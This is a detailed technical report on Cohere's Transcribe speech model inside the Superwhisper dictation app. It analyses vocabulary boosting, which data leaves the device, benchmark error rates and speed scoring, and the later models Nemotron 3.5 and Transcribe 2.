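For all other tokens, λ is zero. Suppose that after "send the signed contract to", the model gives "Angela" a probability of 0.60 and "Anjali" 0.25. With λ = 1, the score for "Anjali" rises from −1.39 to −0.39, which is higher than the −0.51 for "Angela". If the probabilities had been 0.95 and 0.01, the bonus would not have changed the result. A name may consist of several tokens, so the software has to withdraw the bonus if the rest of the name does not follow. Choosing λ is difficult because a low value corrects few names, while a high one produces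 "Anjali" when the user said "Angela".

The bonus can also come from a separate program. evoglyph's *How vocabulary boosting works* describes a dictation app that searches the audio for sequences of speech sounds that closely match the user's terms and makes those terms more likely to be chosen. In the developer's example, "grumpy C" becomes gRPC, a programming tool. This method works without retraining the speech model.

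Correcting the text afterwards works with any speech model. VoiceInk gives the user's list to the language model that tidies the transcript, so the list has no effect for users who turn the tidying off. A language model can use the context, and may restore "Anjali" if the email is a reply to her. But it normally has only the text, not the audio, so it is unlikely to recover the name if the speech model has written something that sounds nothing like it.

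Superwhisper's replacements are a simpler form of correction, in which the user defines fixed substitutions. They work well for turning "at sign" into @ or fixing a surname that always comes out wrong in the same way. Using one to correct "Angela" to "Anjali" would cause errors, because the app would change every Angela, including the correct ones.

James says only that the app's "vocabulary wrapper" for Transcribe "teaches" the model the user's terms. Superwhisper's documentation calls the listed words "recognition hints" that the app sends with the audio. Both descriptions are more consistent with influencing the decoder than with correcting the text afterwards. But the documentation covers all of the app's voice models together, and neither source explains what happens to the hints with Transcribe. James also says that Transcribe "now gets it right the first time", but Superwhisper's own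 tests in August did not support this.

Superwhisper advises users to keep the list short because too many entries can change the model's punctuation and cause it to invent text.

### Rewriting the text and inserting it

Voice to Text mode gives the user the raw transcript, which is enough for many purposes. Message and Mail modes pass the transcript to a language model. For offline use, Superwhisper recommends its own S1-mini, which adds 462 MB to the 1.3 GB for Transcribe.

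S1-mini has 600 million parameters and only cleans up transcripts. The app gives it the transcript with a line of settings for tone, lists and email layout. If the user says that a report is due on Friday and then corrects this to Thursday, S1-mini keeps only Thursday. It also writes numbers as numerals and puts the greeting and sign-off of an email on their own lines. According to DiPlacido, it gets dictated email addresses exactly right 92% of the time, so they are worth checking before sending.

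Superwhisper built S1-mini by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Superwhisper's Hugging Face page for the model, *S1 mini*. The setup Superwhisper recommends for offline dictation therefore does not match James's description of the product in July as "fully Canadian". The model's origin has no effect on privacy. S1-mini also covers only English, which is a bigger drawback for a Canadian product. A customer in Quebec City can transcribe French on the device with Transcribe but cannot tidy it with S1-mini.

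Superwhisper lists several larger on-device language models, including a 14 GB one from OpenAI, that it says run on Apple silicon and Windows. But it also says, in the introduction to its documentation, that offline AI formatting requires S1-mini and that other AI processing needs the internet. These statements conflict, so a French-speaking customer should test a larger model offline before relying on it.

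Finally, the app pastes the text at the cursor. To do this, it briefly puts the text on the clipboard. Since September, its default has been to then restore whatever the user had copied before. In programs that block pasting, it can simulate keystrokes instead, according to Superwhisper's guide to the advanced settings.

### What leaves the device

With Transcribe, the audio stays on the user's computer, but whether the text does too depends on which language model the user chooses. The table compares three setups, based on Superwhisper's guide for sensitive data and its description of the modes.

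| | Transcribe with S1-mini | Transcribe with a cloud language model | S1-Voice with a cloud language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Stays on the device | Stays on the device | Goes to the cloud |
| Transcript | Stays on the device | Goes to the cloud | Goes to the cloud |
| Vocabulary words | Stay on the device | Stay on the device, according to Superwhisper | Go to the cloud |
| On-screen text and clipboard | Stay on the device | Go to the cloud in Super Mode | Go to the cloud in Super Mode |
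| Without internet | Works fully | Only transcription works | Does not work |

The mixed setup in the middle column protects less data than its users may assume, especially in Super Mode, which adapts the text to what is on screen. This mode collects the active program's name, the text in the current input field, any selected text, the user's full name, and anything the user copied during the dictation or in the three seconds before it. S1-mini cannot run Super Mode, and Superwhisper recommends models such as Claude or GPT for it.

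Suppose a lawyer uses Transcribe and a cloud language model to answer a client's email. The lawyer's voice stays on the laptop. But if the client's message is quoted below the reply, it may be part of the input field, so the app may send it to the cloud along with the lawyer's words. According to a November 2025 version of Superwhisper's page on context, the app reads the active window only after transcription finishes. If the lawyer switches to another client's file while waiting, the app may send text from that file instead.

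Superwhisper says the user's vocabulary list never leaves the device when the voice model is local. This claim is also questionable when the language model runs in the cloud. The company says Super Mode corrects spelling based on the user's vocabulary, and a cloud model could hardly do that without receiving at least some of the words.

Superwhisper says that its own cloud models do not store audio or text after a request, and that nobody trains AI models on customers' data. It is less consistent about other companies' models. Its guide for sensitive data says that its agreements with all of these providers include zero data retention, but its *Privacy Policy* says that the providers process requests "under their own terms". The policy also says that the app sends some requests directly to the provider with a temporary key, whereas the overview of models says that all cloud traffic passes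 through Superwhisper's proxy. A direct connection would normally reveal the user's IP address to the provider. A bank or hospital should ask to see the agreements.

Outside testing supports Superwhisper's main promise about on-device models, though it covers only a single session with one version of the app. VoiceTools' *SuperWhisper Review* (2026) tested the Windows app on 30 May, two months before Transcribe was added, and found that no audio left the computer in local mode. In cloud mode, the app uploaded the recording after the user pressed stop. It also sent the name of the active program, the text in the selected field, the clipboard contents and the computer's name.

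Superwhisper can share some information about a dictation even when the setup is fully local. It gives administrators at business customers statistics on the number and length of recordings, the models used and the programs that employees dictated into. The statistics include no audio or text, but the privacy policy does not exempt on-device dictation from them. Crash reports are off by default on a Mac but on by default on Windows, where users can turn them off.

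The app also keeps recordings and transcripts on the computer until the user deletes them, unless the user or employer sets a time limit. Since 13 July, new Mac installations have stored them in a separate folder, but older ones may still use the Documents folder. If the user lets Apple copy Documents to iCloud, as many do, recordings that Transcribe processed on the device could still end up on an American company's servers. Superwhisper recommends moving its folder out of Documents. Clipboard history programs can also keep a copy of every dictation if the user allows it.

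Superwhisper stores the choice of models separately for each mode, so choosing Transcribe in one mode doesn't make the whole app local. New modes normally start with S1-Voice, a cloud model. If someone sets up Message mode with Transcribe and later creates a Mail mode without changing the defaults, Superwhisper will send the audio of their emails to the cloud. Employers can prevent this by switching off Superwhisper's cloud models for all staff, which leaves only on-device models and any that the employer has approved and connected itself.

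## August and September 2026: accuracy and speed inside the app

On an Apple M4, the compressed version of Transcribe in Superwhisper has an average word error rate of 8.4% in English and returns the text 0.45 seconds after the speaker stops. Superwhisper measured this on 2 August 2026, five days after it announced its partnership with Cohere. Transcribe was the most accurate on-device model in the app, but Parakeet was more than six times as fast and made fewer mistakes on unscripted speech.

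### How Superwhisper tests speech models

Superwhisper's *Speech to text benchmarks* (2026) covers 16 models and eight English datasets. The company tests on-device models by running each clip through its app, so the results include the effects of compression and the app's decoding settings. It tests cloud models through their public APIs. Wispr Flow, a rival dictation app, has no public API, so Superwhisper runs the same clips through that app and collects the text it types.

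Each dataset counts equally in the average, whatever its size. Superwhisper also measures the median time to finish transcribing clips of 8 to 15 seconds, which it considers the length of an ordinary dictation. This measure is closer to what a user experiences than the leaderboard's speed factor.

All eight datasets are in English, so there is no published French error rate for the version of Transcribe in the app, even though the two companies presented the product as Canadian.

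### Results by type of speech

The table compares Transcribe with both versions of Parakeet, which were tested on the same M4, and with Scribe v2, a cloud model from ElevenLabs. Common Voice is Mozilla's collection of recordings by volunteers.

| Dataset | Type of speech | Transcribe | Parakeet v3 | Parakeet v2 | Scribe v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech other | Audiobooks | 2.2% | 5.9% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
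| Common Voice, Australian | Sentences read aloud | 2.8% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Loquacious | Conversation in varied conditions | 5.2% | 7.7% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| AMI | Meetings | 7.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| Earnings 22 | Earnings calls | 8.0% | 12.6% | 11.1% | 8.0% |
| Phonetic vocabulary | Terms that sound like common words | 8.9% | 15.1% | 13.6% | 7.2% |
| Earnings 22 with vocabulary | Earnings calls, names supplied | 13.8% | 15.0% | 15.3% | 12.5% |
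| Common Voice, spontaneous | Unscripted speech | 18.5% | 13.4% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| Average | | 8.4% | 10.7% | 10.4% | 7.5% |

Transcribe beat Parakeet v3 on seven of the eight datasets and made about a fifth fewer errors on average. With the Australian readers, it made fewer than half as many errors. Superwhisper (2026) found Parakeet v2, the older English-only model, slightly more accurate than v3, so v3's main advantage over v2 is its extra languages.

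The exception is serious because the unscripted Common Voice recordings are probably the closest of the eight to real dictation. In each one, a single speaker makes up sentences while talking, with pauses and restarts. Transcribe got almost one word in five wrong. On the same clips, Superwhisper (2026) measured an error rate of 13.4% for Parakeet v3, and Superwhisper's *OpenAI GPT Transcribe* (2026) reports 8.6% for OpenAI's cloud model. Even Whisper Large v2, a model from 2022, did slightly better than Transcribe, at 17.7% (Superwhisper, 2026).

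Superwhisper does not explain this result. The human transcripts may include every "um" and repeated word, in which case a model that leaves these out gets an error for each. Transcribe may also have invented text during the pauses. The test took place before the app removed silence by default, so later versions may do better. Separate counts of added and missing words would help distinguish the two explanations, but Superwhisper's results page for Transcribe gives only the combined error rate.

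This one dataset also determines how Transcribe compares with the best cloud models. Without it, Transcribe's average would be 6.9%, ahead of Scribe v2 (7.3%) and OpenAI's model (7.7%). That is impressive for a 1.3 GB model running on a laptop, though many people's dictation will sound more like the excluded dataset.

### A 150-word email

The table converts each model's average error rate into errors per 150-word email, which takes about a minute to dictate. A dash marks a figure missing from Superwhisper's overview tables. The last column is Superwhisper's own score, which combines accuracy and waiting time.

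| Model | Runs | Word error rate | Errors in 150 words | Wait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1-Voice | Cloud | 6.6% | 10 | – | 84 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Cloud | 7.5% | 11 | 0.86 s | 81 |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | Cloud | 7.8% | 12 | 0.79 s | 80 |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Cloud | 8.2% | 12 | 2.34 s | 69 |
| Transcribe | On device | 8.4% | 13 | 0.45 s | 79 |
| Wispr Flow, cleanup off | Cloud | 8.7% | 13 | 1.28 s | 75 |
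| Deepgram Nova 3 | Cloud | 10.1% | 15 | 0.66 s | 75 |
| Parakeet v2 | On device | 10.4% | 16 | 0.06 s | 74 |
| Parakeet v3 | On device | 10.7% | 16 | 0.07 s | 73 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | On device | 10.9% | 16 | – | – |
| Whisper Large v3 | On device | 13.0% | 20 | – | – |

Error rates vary widely around the averages. The email would have about three errors at Transcribe's error rate on audiobooks and 28 at its rate on spontaneous speech.

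S1-Voice, Superwhisper's own cloud model, had the lowest error rate. DiPlacido reported 6.8% on 19 August, and Superwhisper reported 6.6% on 3 September. Someone who chooses Transcribe to keep audio on the device therefore gets about three more errors per email than with S1-Voice. The company's previous cloud model, Ultra, was less accurate than Transcribe, with a 10.6% error rate in Superwhisper's tests (2026).

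Transcribe also had a slightly lower average error rate than Wispr Flow, the market leader, and returned text almost three times as fast. However, the test in Superwhisper's *Wispr Flow (raw)* (2026) had Flow's automatic cleanup switched off so that its output could be compared word for word with a transcript. This is fair to the speech models, but most of Flow's customers use it with cleanup on. Flow was also far better than Transcribe on spontaneous speech, with an error rate of 11.0% against 18.5%.

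The best model on Superwhisper's free plan, Whisper Large v3 Turbo, makes about four more errors per email than Transcribe and runs at a speed factor of 9.4, compared with Transcribe's 24, according to Superwhisper. Turbo is nearly as accurate as the paid Parakeet models, so free users who can tolerate its slower speed lose little accuracy by not paying for them.

### How the score treats speed

Superwhisper gives accuracy three quarters of the weight in its score and waiting time one quarter. Accuracy earns nothing at a word error rate of 30%, because the company believes that a transcript with almost one word in three wrong takes longer to fix than to retype. Any wait of less than a second earns full marks, and a wait of eight seconds earns none. With the error rate in percent, the formula is

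score = 100 × [0.75 × (1 − WER / 30) + 0.25 × T]

where T is the mark for waiting time, from 0 to 1. Transcribe's wait is under a second, so T is 1 and its score is 100 × [0.75 × (1 − 8.4 / 30) + 0.25], or 79.

Superwhisper does not give the formula for waits between one and eight seconds, but its published scores fit

T = 1 − ln(t) / ln(8)

where t is the wait in seconds. Each doubling of the wait beyond one second then costs about eight points. Google's model, with a wait of 2.34 seconds in Superwhisper's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (2026), gets a T of 0.59 and loses ten points. It therefore scores 69, ten points below Transcribe, despite a slightly lower error rate.

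Parakeet's extra speed doesn't raise its score under this rule. Its wait of 0.07 seconds gets 25 points, the same as Transcribe's wait of 0.45 seconds, and it would still get 25 if it took almost a full second. Only accuracy affects the ranking among these models.

A stricter rule would put Parakeet v3 ahead of Transcribe. If full marks required a wait of no more than a tenth of a second and the rest of the curve kept the same shape, Transcribe would score 70 and Parakeet v3 would still score 73. Superwhisper's choice is defensible, since most people lose more time to a wrong word than to half a second of waiting, but it makes the scores a poor guide to which model feels faster.

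The difference in speed also depends on the Mac. On an M4 Max, a more powerful chip, the wait for Transcribe fell from 0.45 to 0.18 seconds, while the wait for Parakeet v3 barely changed. Transcribe runs on the graphics processor, which is much larger in the M4 Max. Parakeet runs on the Neural Engine, a part of Apple's chips designed for AI models, which differs little between the two chips. A faster Mac therefore removes much of Transcribe's speed disadvantage, but on a slower one the wait may well become noticeable.

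### Names and technical terms

James promised in July that, with the app's custom vocabulary, Transcribe would get names and jargon right "the first time". Superwhisper's earnings-call test checks this directly by supplying the company and product names in advance and measuring recall, the share of those terms that appear correctly in the transcript. Transcribe's recall was 69.1% on the M4 and 82.4% on the M4 Max.

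On sentences with terms that resemble ordinary words, the figures were 68.6% and 77.1%. The cloud models were mostly better at this. On the earnings calls, Superwhisper (2026) measured a recall of 96.3% for Scribe v2 and 90.4% for OpenAI's model. Wispr Flow did worse than Transcribe, at 63.6%.

A faster processor should change only how long the model takes, so the gap between the two Macs in recognising names is strange, and it is too large to be chance. Superwhisper does not give the number of terms, but nearly all the published percentages fit a list of 188. In that case, Transcribe got 130 right on the M4 and 155 on the M4 Max. The gap was larger for Parakeet v3, which scored 54.8% on the M4 and 91.5% on the M4 Max.

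Superwhisper has not explained the difference, but the hardware is unlikely to be the cause, because Parakeet v2 reached 90.4% recall on an M4 in a test on 6 August. The app or its settings may have changed between the M4 Max tests on 31 July and the low M4 results on 2 August.

The F-scores that Superwhisper also publishes offer a further clue. An F-score normally combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of listed terms in the output that the speaker actually said:

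F = 2PR / (P + R)

On the M4, Transcribe's F-score of 81.3% and recall of 69.1% imply a precision of about 99%, so it missed many names but almost never inserted one by mistake. On the M4 Max, its precision was about 97%. Parakeet v3's precision fell from about 98% to 94% as its recall rose. The app may have favoured the listed words more strongly in the tests of 31 July, which would explain the increase in both correct and false names. This fits the figures for earnings calls, but Parakeet's recall on the other vocabulary test was lower on the M4 Max, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

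These figures don't show how much the custom vocabulary helps, because Superwhisper does not publish recall without it. Comparing error rates on the two earnings-call datasets doesn't show this either, because the dataset with vocabulary probably uses harder passages from the calls. Transcribe's error rate was 8.0% on the dataset without vocabulary and 13.8% on the one with it. The cloud models' error rates were also higher with vocabulary, and Deepgram's Nova 3 went from 9.8% to 18.9% (Superwhisper, 2026). Supplying the correct names is unlikely to make every model that much less accurate.

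### A test by a competing app

Wasper, another Mac dictation app, offers the same three families of on-device models. Wasper's *Accuracy and speed don't have one winner* (2026) reports a test run on 16 August on a MacBook Pro with a 2021 M1 Pro chip and 16 GB of memory. To test short English dictation, Wasper used 27 recordings of around ten seconds from FLEURS, a Google dataset of people reading sentences aloud.

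| Model | Word error rate | Character error rate | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | 4.8% | 2.4% | 20.3 |
| Parakeet | 5.7% | 3.1% | 63.5 |
| Whisper | 7.4% | 5.0% | 5.3 |

The results rank the models in the same order as Superwhisper's. They also suggest that Transcribe is practical on older Macs. At a speed factor of 20.3, a ten-second clip takes about half a second, close to the wait Superwhisper measured on the newer M4. But Wasper timed the speech engine directly, so its figures leave out anything else the app does before the text appears.

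The difference in accuracy between Transcribe and Parakeet is less certain. At a normal speaking pace, 27 such clips contain about 675 words, so Transcribe made roughly 32 errors and Parakeet 38. One garbled sentence could reverse their order. Wasper advertises 3,960 measured transcriptions, but these come from only 264 recordings in nine languages. The total matches three passes over every recording with each of five setups: all three models with the language chosen in advance, and Parakeet and Whisper again with automatic detection. Transcribing the same recording again improves the estimate of speed but adds little evidence about accuracy.

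Automatic detection did not change the English error rates of Parakeet or Whisper, but it slowed Whisper from 5.3 to 4.0 times real time. Wasper did not offer automatic detection for Transcribe, although Superwhisper already did.

### Three error rates for one model

By the end of August, Transcribe had three published English error rates: 5.35% in James's announcement, which cites the Open ASR Leaderboard, 8.4% in Superwhisper's benchmark and 4.8% in Wasper's. Compression is unlikely to have caused the difference between 5.35% and 8.4%. On the three datasets that Superwhisper's benchmark shares with the leaderboard, the compressed model had lower error rates than Cohere reported in March for the full one: 7.4% against 8.15% on AMI, 8.0% against 10.84% on earnings calls, and 2.2% against 2.37% on the harder audiobooks.

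Compression cannot have improved the model, so the clips, the reference transcripts or the normalisation must have differed. But serious damage from compression would probably show here. The higher average comes mainly from the spontaneous speech and the two vocabulary tests, which have no counterpart on the leaderboard. Across the other five datasets, the app's version averages 5.1%. Wasper's 4.8% is also plausible for sentences read aloud, which are easier to transcribe than a meeting or an unscripted message.

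Other models' results vary at least as much. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* cites an error rate of 2.6%, measured by the research company Artificial Analysis, for the model that had 8.2% in Superwhisper's benchmark. How a company runs a model can also matter. In Casablanca's *Why Your ASR Benchmark Isn't Telling You the Whole Truth*, Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 4.1% on 1,000 German recordings when one cloud host ran it and 10.1% when another did. Casablanca lists numerical precision, audio preprocessing and decoding among the possible causes. These differences are a good reason for Superwhisper to test its actual app and not rely on Cohere's figures.

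Superwhisper and Wasper each had a commercial interest in their tests. Superwhisper sells access to Transcribe, had just announced a partnership with its maker, and also makes the model that came first in the benchmark. It chose the datasets and the scoring rule, but it published Transcribe's poor result on spontaneous speech and the higher vocabulary recall of its cloud competitors. Wasper sells its app for $29 and offers all three model families, so it has little reason to favour one of them, but it benefits from the conclusion that users need a choice. Cohere used the leaderboard to promote Transcribe, though Hugging Face ran the evaluation.

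All three sources found Transcribe more accurate but slower than Parakeet. Transcribe made about a seventh fewer errors than Parakeet v3 on the leaderboard, a fifth fewer in Superwhisper's benchmark and a sixth fewer than Parakeet in Wasper's. The rough agreement between these figures is better evidence of Transcribe's accuracy advantage than any of the three error rates alone.

### Choosing between Transcribe and Parakeet

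Suppose again that a user dictates a 150-word email in a minute. At the average speeds in Superwhisper's benchmark, Transcribe needs about 2.5 seconds to process it and Parakeet v3 about half a second, but Transcribe makes three to four fewer errors. Transcribe therefore saves time overall if correcting an error takes more than about 0.6 seconds, and finding and retyping a word nearly always takes longer than that. Even if the user leaves most errors alone, having one fewer to correct should make up for the extra two seconds.

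This calculation favours Transcribe for people who speak in complete sentences, as many do when dictating a formal letter. Transcribe also suits people with strong accents, if the results for Australian English are a guide. The benchmark favours Parakeet for people who think aloud. At the error rates for spontaneous speech, the same email would have about 28 errors with Transcribe and 20 with Parakeet, and Parakeet would still be faster.

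Parakeet v2's 90.4% recall of names on an M4 makes it attractive to an English speaker whose emails contain many client and product names. But Superwhisper tested it four days after Transcribe, so if a change to the app caused the low results on 2 August, Transcribe may now do better as well. A user with a long client list could compare the models by dictating twenty of the names with each.

Speed matters more for long recordings. On an M4, Transcribe would take about two and a half minutes to process an hour-long meeting, compared with half a minute for Parakeet v3. Transcribe's accuracy advantage on the AMI meetings may still justify the wait, since the user isn't holding a key and waiting for the text, as they would be during dictation.

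Developers of dictation apps disagree about which model to recommend. Superwhisper calls Transcribe its most accurate local model. VoiceInk's *Recommended Models* puts Parakeet Ultra, a further-trained version of Parakeet v3, first for local dictation on Apple chips and lists Transcribe below it. Parakeet Ultra can also show text while the user is still speaking, and word error rates and waiting times don't measure this ability.

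## October to December 2026: newer models and Transcribe 2

Cohere released a successor to Transcribe on 7 December 2026, less than nine months after the original. Six weeks earlier, Nvidia, the maker of Parakeet, had released a much larger speech model that can label speakers and follow written instructions but is too big for most laptops. Cohere's release included a version that may be small enough for a phone.

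### Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe

NVIDIA (2026) announced Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe on 28 October. The model transcribes 40 languages and ranked first among open models for English at the time. Users give it a recording and a plain-language instruction, such as "Translate this audio into English" or a request to list the decisions made in a meeting.

The decoder is a complete language model, a design that Cohere avoided in Transcribe for the sake of speed. Most speech models learn one set of conventions in training, such as whether to write "twenty-five" or "25" and whether to keep hesitations. Nemotron's decoder lets users change these conventions with each request, according to PyTorchKR's *NVIDIA, 40개 언어 받아쓰기와 화자 구분, 번역을 한 모델로 처리하는 Nemotron 3.5* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers. Users can also put names and technical terms in the instruction, as a built-in form of custom vocabulary.

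For speaker labels, the encoder has two branches. One computes features of what was said, and the other, a separately trained network that tracks up to eight voices, computes features of who is speaking. The encoder adds the two together before passing them to the language model, which can then write speaker markers along with the words. Older systems usually transcribe the recording first and match the words to speakers afterwards, which can attribute a word near a change of speaker to the wrong person. Nemotron labels speakers in only 13 of its 40 languages.

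Nvidia reports a speaker-attributed error rate of 15.8% on full-length meetings and phone calls, according to TrustList's *Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B-A4B* (2026). This rate includes correct words attributed to the wrong speaker, so it isn't comparable with ordinary word error rates. Across seven languages on the multilingual leaderboard, Nvidia measured an average error rate of 4.62% for its model, compared with 6.49% for Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR.

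At the launch, *Nvidia releases all-in-one adaptable Nemotron 3.5 audio transcription and translation model* (Dotson, 2026) also gave a much worse error rate of 30.8% "out of the box", 20.8% with careful prompting and 11.8% after further training, for a benchmark of Indian medical speech. All three figures probably come from that benchmark, since a model that got almost a third of ordinary English words wrong could not have led a ranking. If so, they are encouraging for anyone who dictates specialist vocabulary, because better prompting alone removed about a third of the errors.

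### Why Nemotron does not fit most laptops

Nemotron has 34 billion parameters but uses only about 4.3 billion of them for each token. The often-quoted total of 30 billion leaves out the audio encoder. The language model is a mixture of experts, which means that some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. For an input x, such a layer computes

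y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ is an expert, gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. The layer skips the rest, which saves most of the computation.

It does not save memory. The router may choose one set of experts for "signed" and another for "contract", and since nobody knows in advance which ones a dictation will need, all of them have to be in memory. The 34 billion parameters take up 68 GB at 16 bits each. Nvidia's example setup uses an H100, a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. Even at 4 bits, the parameters take up 17 GB, which is more than a 16 GB laptop has. Transcribe is a 1.3 GB download in Superwhisper.

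Keeping the experts on the laptop's drive and loading them when needed would be too slow for dictation. The active part of the language model has about 3.5 billion parameters, or 1.75 GB at 4 bits. A drive that reads 5 GB a second would take about a third of a second to load that for each token, or around 12 seconds for the 35 tokens in a ten-second dictation. Some layers are used for every token and could stay in memory, which would shorten the wait, but probably not to the half-second that Transcribe takes.

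Dotson infers from the 4 billion active parameters that the model fits on "reasonably small hardware". The examples are a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, and a DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI developers. Both have 128 GB of memory. PyTorchKR lists a consumer graphics card, the 32 GB RTX 5090, but only for the 4-bit version.

Nemotron suits a company that transcribes meetings on its own server. It accepts recordings of up to an hour. Dotson, who says it can process 100 hours of audio, appears to have confused recording length with speed. Nvidia reports a speed factor of 2,238 on one server graphics card, enough to transcribe 100 hours of audio in two minutes and 41 seconds. TrustList notes that the open-source software available at release ran about half as fast.

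### Transcribe 2 and Nano

Cohere released two new models, Transcribe 2 with 2 billion parameters and Transcribe 2 Nano with 450 million. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence and keep the first model's general design, with a Fast Conformer encoder and a small Transformer decoder. Cohere calls Transcribe 2 the most accurate open-weight model on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a position Nemotron had held for less than six weeks.

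Cohere's summary of the release gives the rank without a score. Local Model Watch's *Cohere Transcribe 2 (2B/450M) 音声認識モデル* (2026), which describes the model card, also omits the score but adds that Transcribe 2 leads the far-field leaderboard too. Cohere claims 30% fewer English errors than the first model. That would reduce the 5.35% average error rate that Superwhisper quoted for Transcribe in July to about 3.7%, but this is an estimate, not a published result.

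The table gives Cohere's figures for both models. The 4-bit sizes are estimates that assume 4.5 bits per parameter, as in the MLX format described earlier. Nano's 16-bit size is calculated from its parameter count.

| | Transcribe 2 | Transcribe 2 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 450 million |
| Languages | 14 | 14 |
| Average error on FLEURS | 2.99% | 4.51% |
| Invented text on audio without speech | 0.00% | 0.61% |
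| Size at 16 bits | 4.0 GB | about 0.9 GB |
| Size at 4 bits | about 1.2 GB | about 0.25 GB |

FLEURS speakers read from a text, so error rates will be higher for someone thinking aloud. Cohere counted wrong characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean but wrong words in the other 11 languages, so the averages mix two measures. Nano makes about 50% more errors than the larger model.

The figures for invented text come from HushBench, which uses recordings without speech. The first model's most serious limit for dictation was its tendency to turn background noise into words. Transcribe 2's result of 0.00% is excellent, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test. If HushBench counts clips, Nano's 0.61% implies at least 163 of them. With no failures in 163 clips, Transcribe 2's true rate could still be almost 2%. The test also does not cover pauses within a dictation, where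 a decoder that has already written half a sentence may be more likely to keep adding words. Superwhisper's silence removal therefore remains useful.

### Language detection, timestamps and clean transcripts

Cohere added three features to the new models, each addressing something the first model could not do. Cohere said in its launch post that users had asked for them.

Transcribe needed a language code, so Superwhisper had to add its own language detector. Transcribe 2 can identify the language itself, and the user can still set it by hand. Local Model Watch reports that it also handles dialects and mixed-language sentences accurately in clips of at least four seconds, or about ten words. That would help the Montreal office where people switch between French and English, but it may still get short messages wrong, such as "Oui, Thursday works", which takes less than two seconds to say.

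The second addition is word-level timestamps. A head is a small output layer that uses the features an encoder has already computed. Transcribe 2 has two heads for timestamps besides its decoder. Local Model Watch does not explain how they divide the work, but Nemotron's timestamp head uses CTC, and the method is a good illustration. At every position in the audio, the head estimates the probability of each token. Once the decoder has written the text, the software looks for the positions that fit it best. In simplified form, it chooses times t₁ < t₂ < … to maximise

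Σ log P(yᵢ at position tᵢ)

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the finished text. The order of the words is fixed, so the software only has to decide where each one goes. If "contract" fits best from position 20 and each position lasts 80 milliseconds, the word starts 1.6 seconds into the clip.

This adds little computation, because the encoder runs only once for both the text and the times. The separate model Alibaba uses to time Qwen3-ASR's transcripts is larger than the whole of Nano. The heads can also time an existing transcript, such as minutes someone has corrected by hand.

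In Superwhisper's meeting feature, timestamps could let the user click on a doubtful word and hear it again. They also make it easier to add speaker labels, which Cohere does not list among the new features. A separate model can work out who spoke when, and the app can then use the timestamps to match each word to a speaker. Errors from that model carry over into the transcript, a problem that Nemotron's combined design is meant to avoid.

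The third feature is a choice between verbatim transcripts, which keep filler words and repetitions, and clean transcripts, which leave them out. The first model didn't offer this choice, so an app had to remove every "um" afterwards to produce tidy text. If clean mode works well in French, a French-speaking customer in Quebec City, whom the English-only S1-mini can't help, could get lightly tidied text without sending anything to the cloud. Clean mode doesn't do everything S1-mini does, though, so someone who says "Friday, no, Thursday" may well get both days.

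Verbatim mode could also help explain the first model's 18.5% error rate on spontaneous speech in Superwhisper's benchmark. Superwhisper could run the same recordings through Transcribe 2 in both modes. A much lower error rate in verbatim mode would suggest that the first model's rate was high because the human transcripts included every "um", while a small difference would suggest real mistakes.

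### The speed claims

Cohere advertises speeds of 8,700 and 20,000 times real time for the two models. Transcribing an hour-long meeting would take 0.4 seconds at the lower speed and 0.2 at the higher one. In its summary of the release, Cohere attributes the serving speed to vLLM, a program for running models on servers, but doesn't name the processor.

The processor is probably newer than the A100 on which the leaderboard measured the first Transcribe at 525. That model's encoder did about 24 billion multiplications for each second of audio. If Transcribe 2's encoder is similar and the lower speed is for Transcribe 2, the computer has to do about 210 trillion multiplications a second. An A100 can do at most 156 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. Cohere must therefore have used a faster processor, reduced the precision or reduced the computation the encoder needs. Whichever it did, most of the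 increase from 525 to 8,700 may not come from the model itself.

Laptops don't reach such server speeds either. The first Transcribe had a speed factor of only 24 in Superwhisper on an Apple M4. Transcribe 2 has about the same number of parameters, so the wait will probably be similar, at around half a second, unless Cohere has made the encoder more efficient. Nano has less than a quarter as many parameters and might take a tenth of a second, close to Parakeet's time.

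### Transcribe 2 in Superwhisper

Cohere's launch post lists Superwhisper, Handy and Spokenly among the dictation apps where people can use Transcribe 2. This is the clearest sign so far that the partnership extends beyond the model released in March.

Cohere does not say in the announcement how each app runs the model. It published the weights but also offers the model through its API and Model Vault, so customers who chose Transcribe for privacy should check that they have selected a downloaded version. In the same list of highlights, Cohere mentions only Transcribe 2 with dictation apps, and lists Nano separately as a model for edge devices (phones and other small computers).

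Superwhisper should be able to reuse much of its earlier work, since the encoder and decoder are the same types as before. Compressed to 4 bits, Transcribe 2 would be about the same download size as its predecessor. The timestamp heads and language detection are new, but an app can leave out features it does not need. On 7 December, Local Model Watch did not find Transcribe 2 on the supported-model lists of three widely used programs, including vLLM and Apple's mlx-lm. It warns that this does not prove the model won't run there. Superwhisper runs its own speech software anyway.

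The app's August measurements, an error rate of 8.4% and a wait of 0.45 seconds, apply only to the first model. If Cohere's 30% improvement held across Superwhisper's benchmark, the error rate would fall to about 5.9%, or nine errors in a 150-word email instead of 13. That would be better than S1-Voice's 6.6%, and customers would no longer have to give up accuracy to keep their audio on the device. But an average improvement may not extend to unscripted speech, where the first model did worse than Parakeet.

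### What Nano could change

Nano matters most for phones. BetaKit reported in July that the all-Canadian product could run on a phone, but the first Transcribe needed about 2.5 GB of memory at its peak, even at 4 bits. Nano's parameters would take up about 0.25 GB at 4 bits and less than 1 GB at 16 bits, so developers could skip the strongest compression, which reduces accuracy. Nano should also use less battery because it does less computation for each second of speech.

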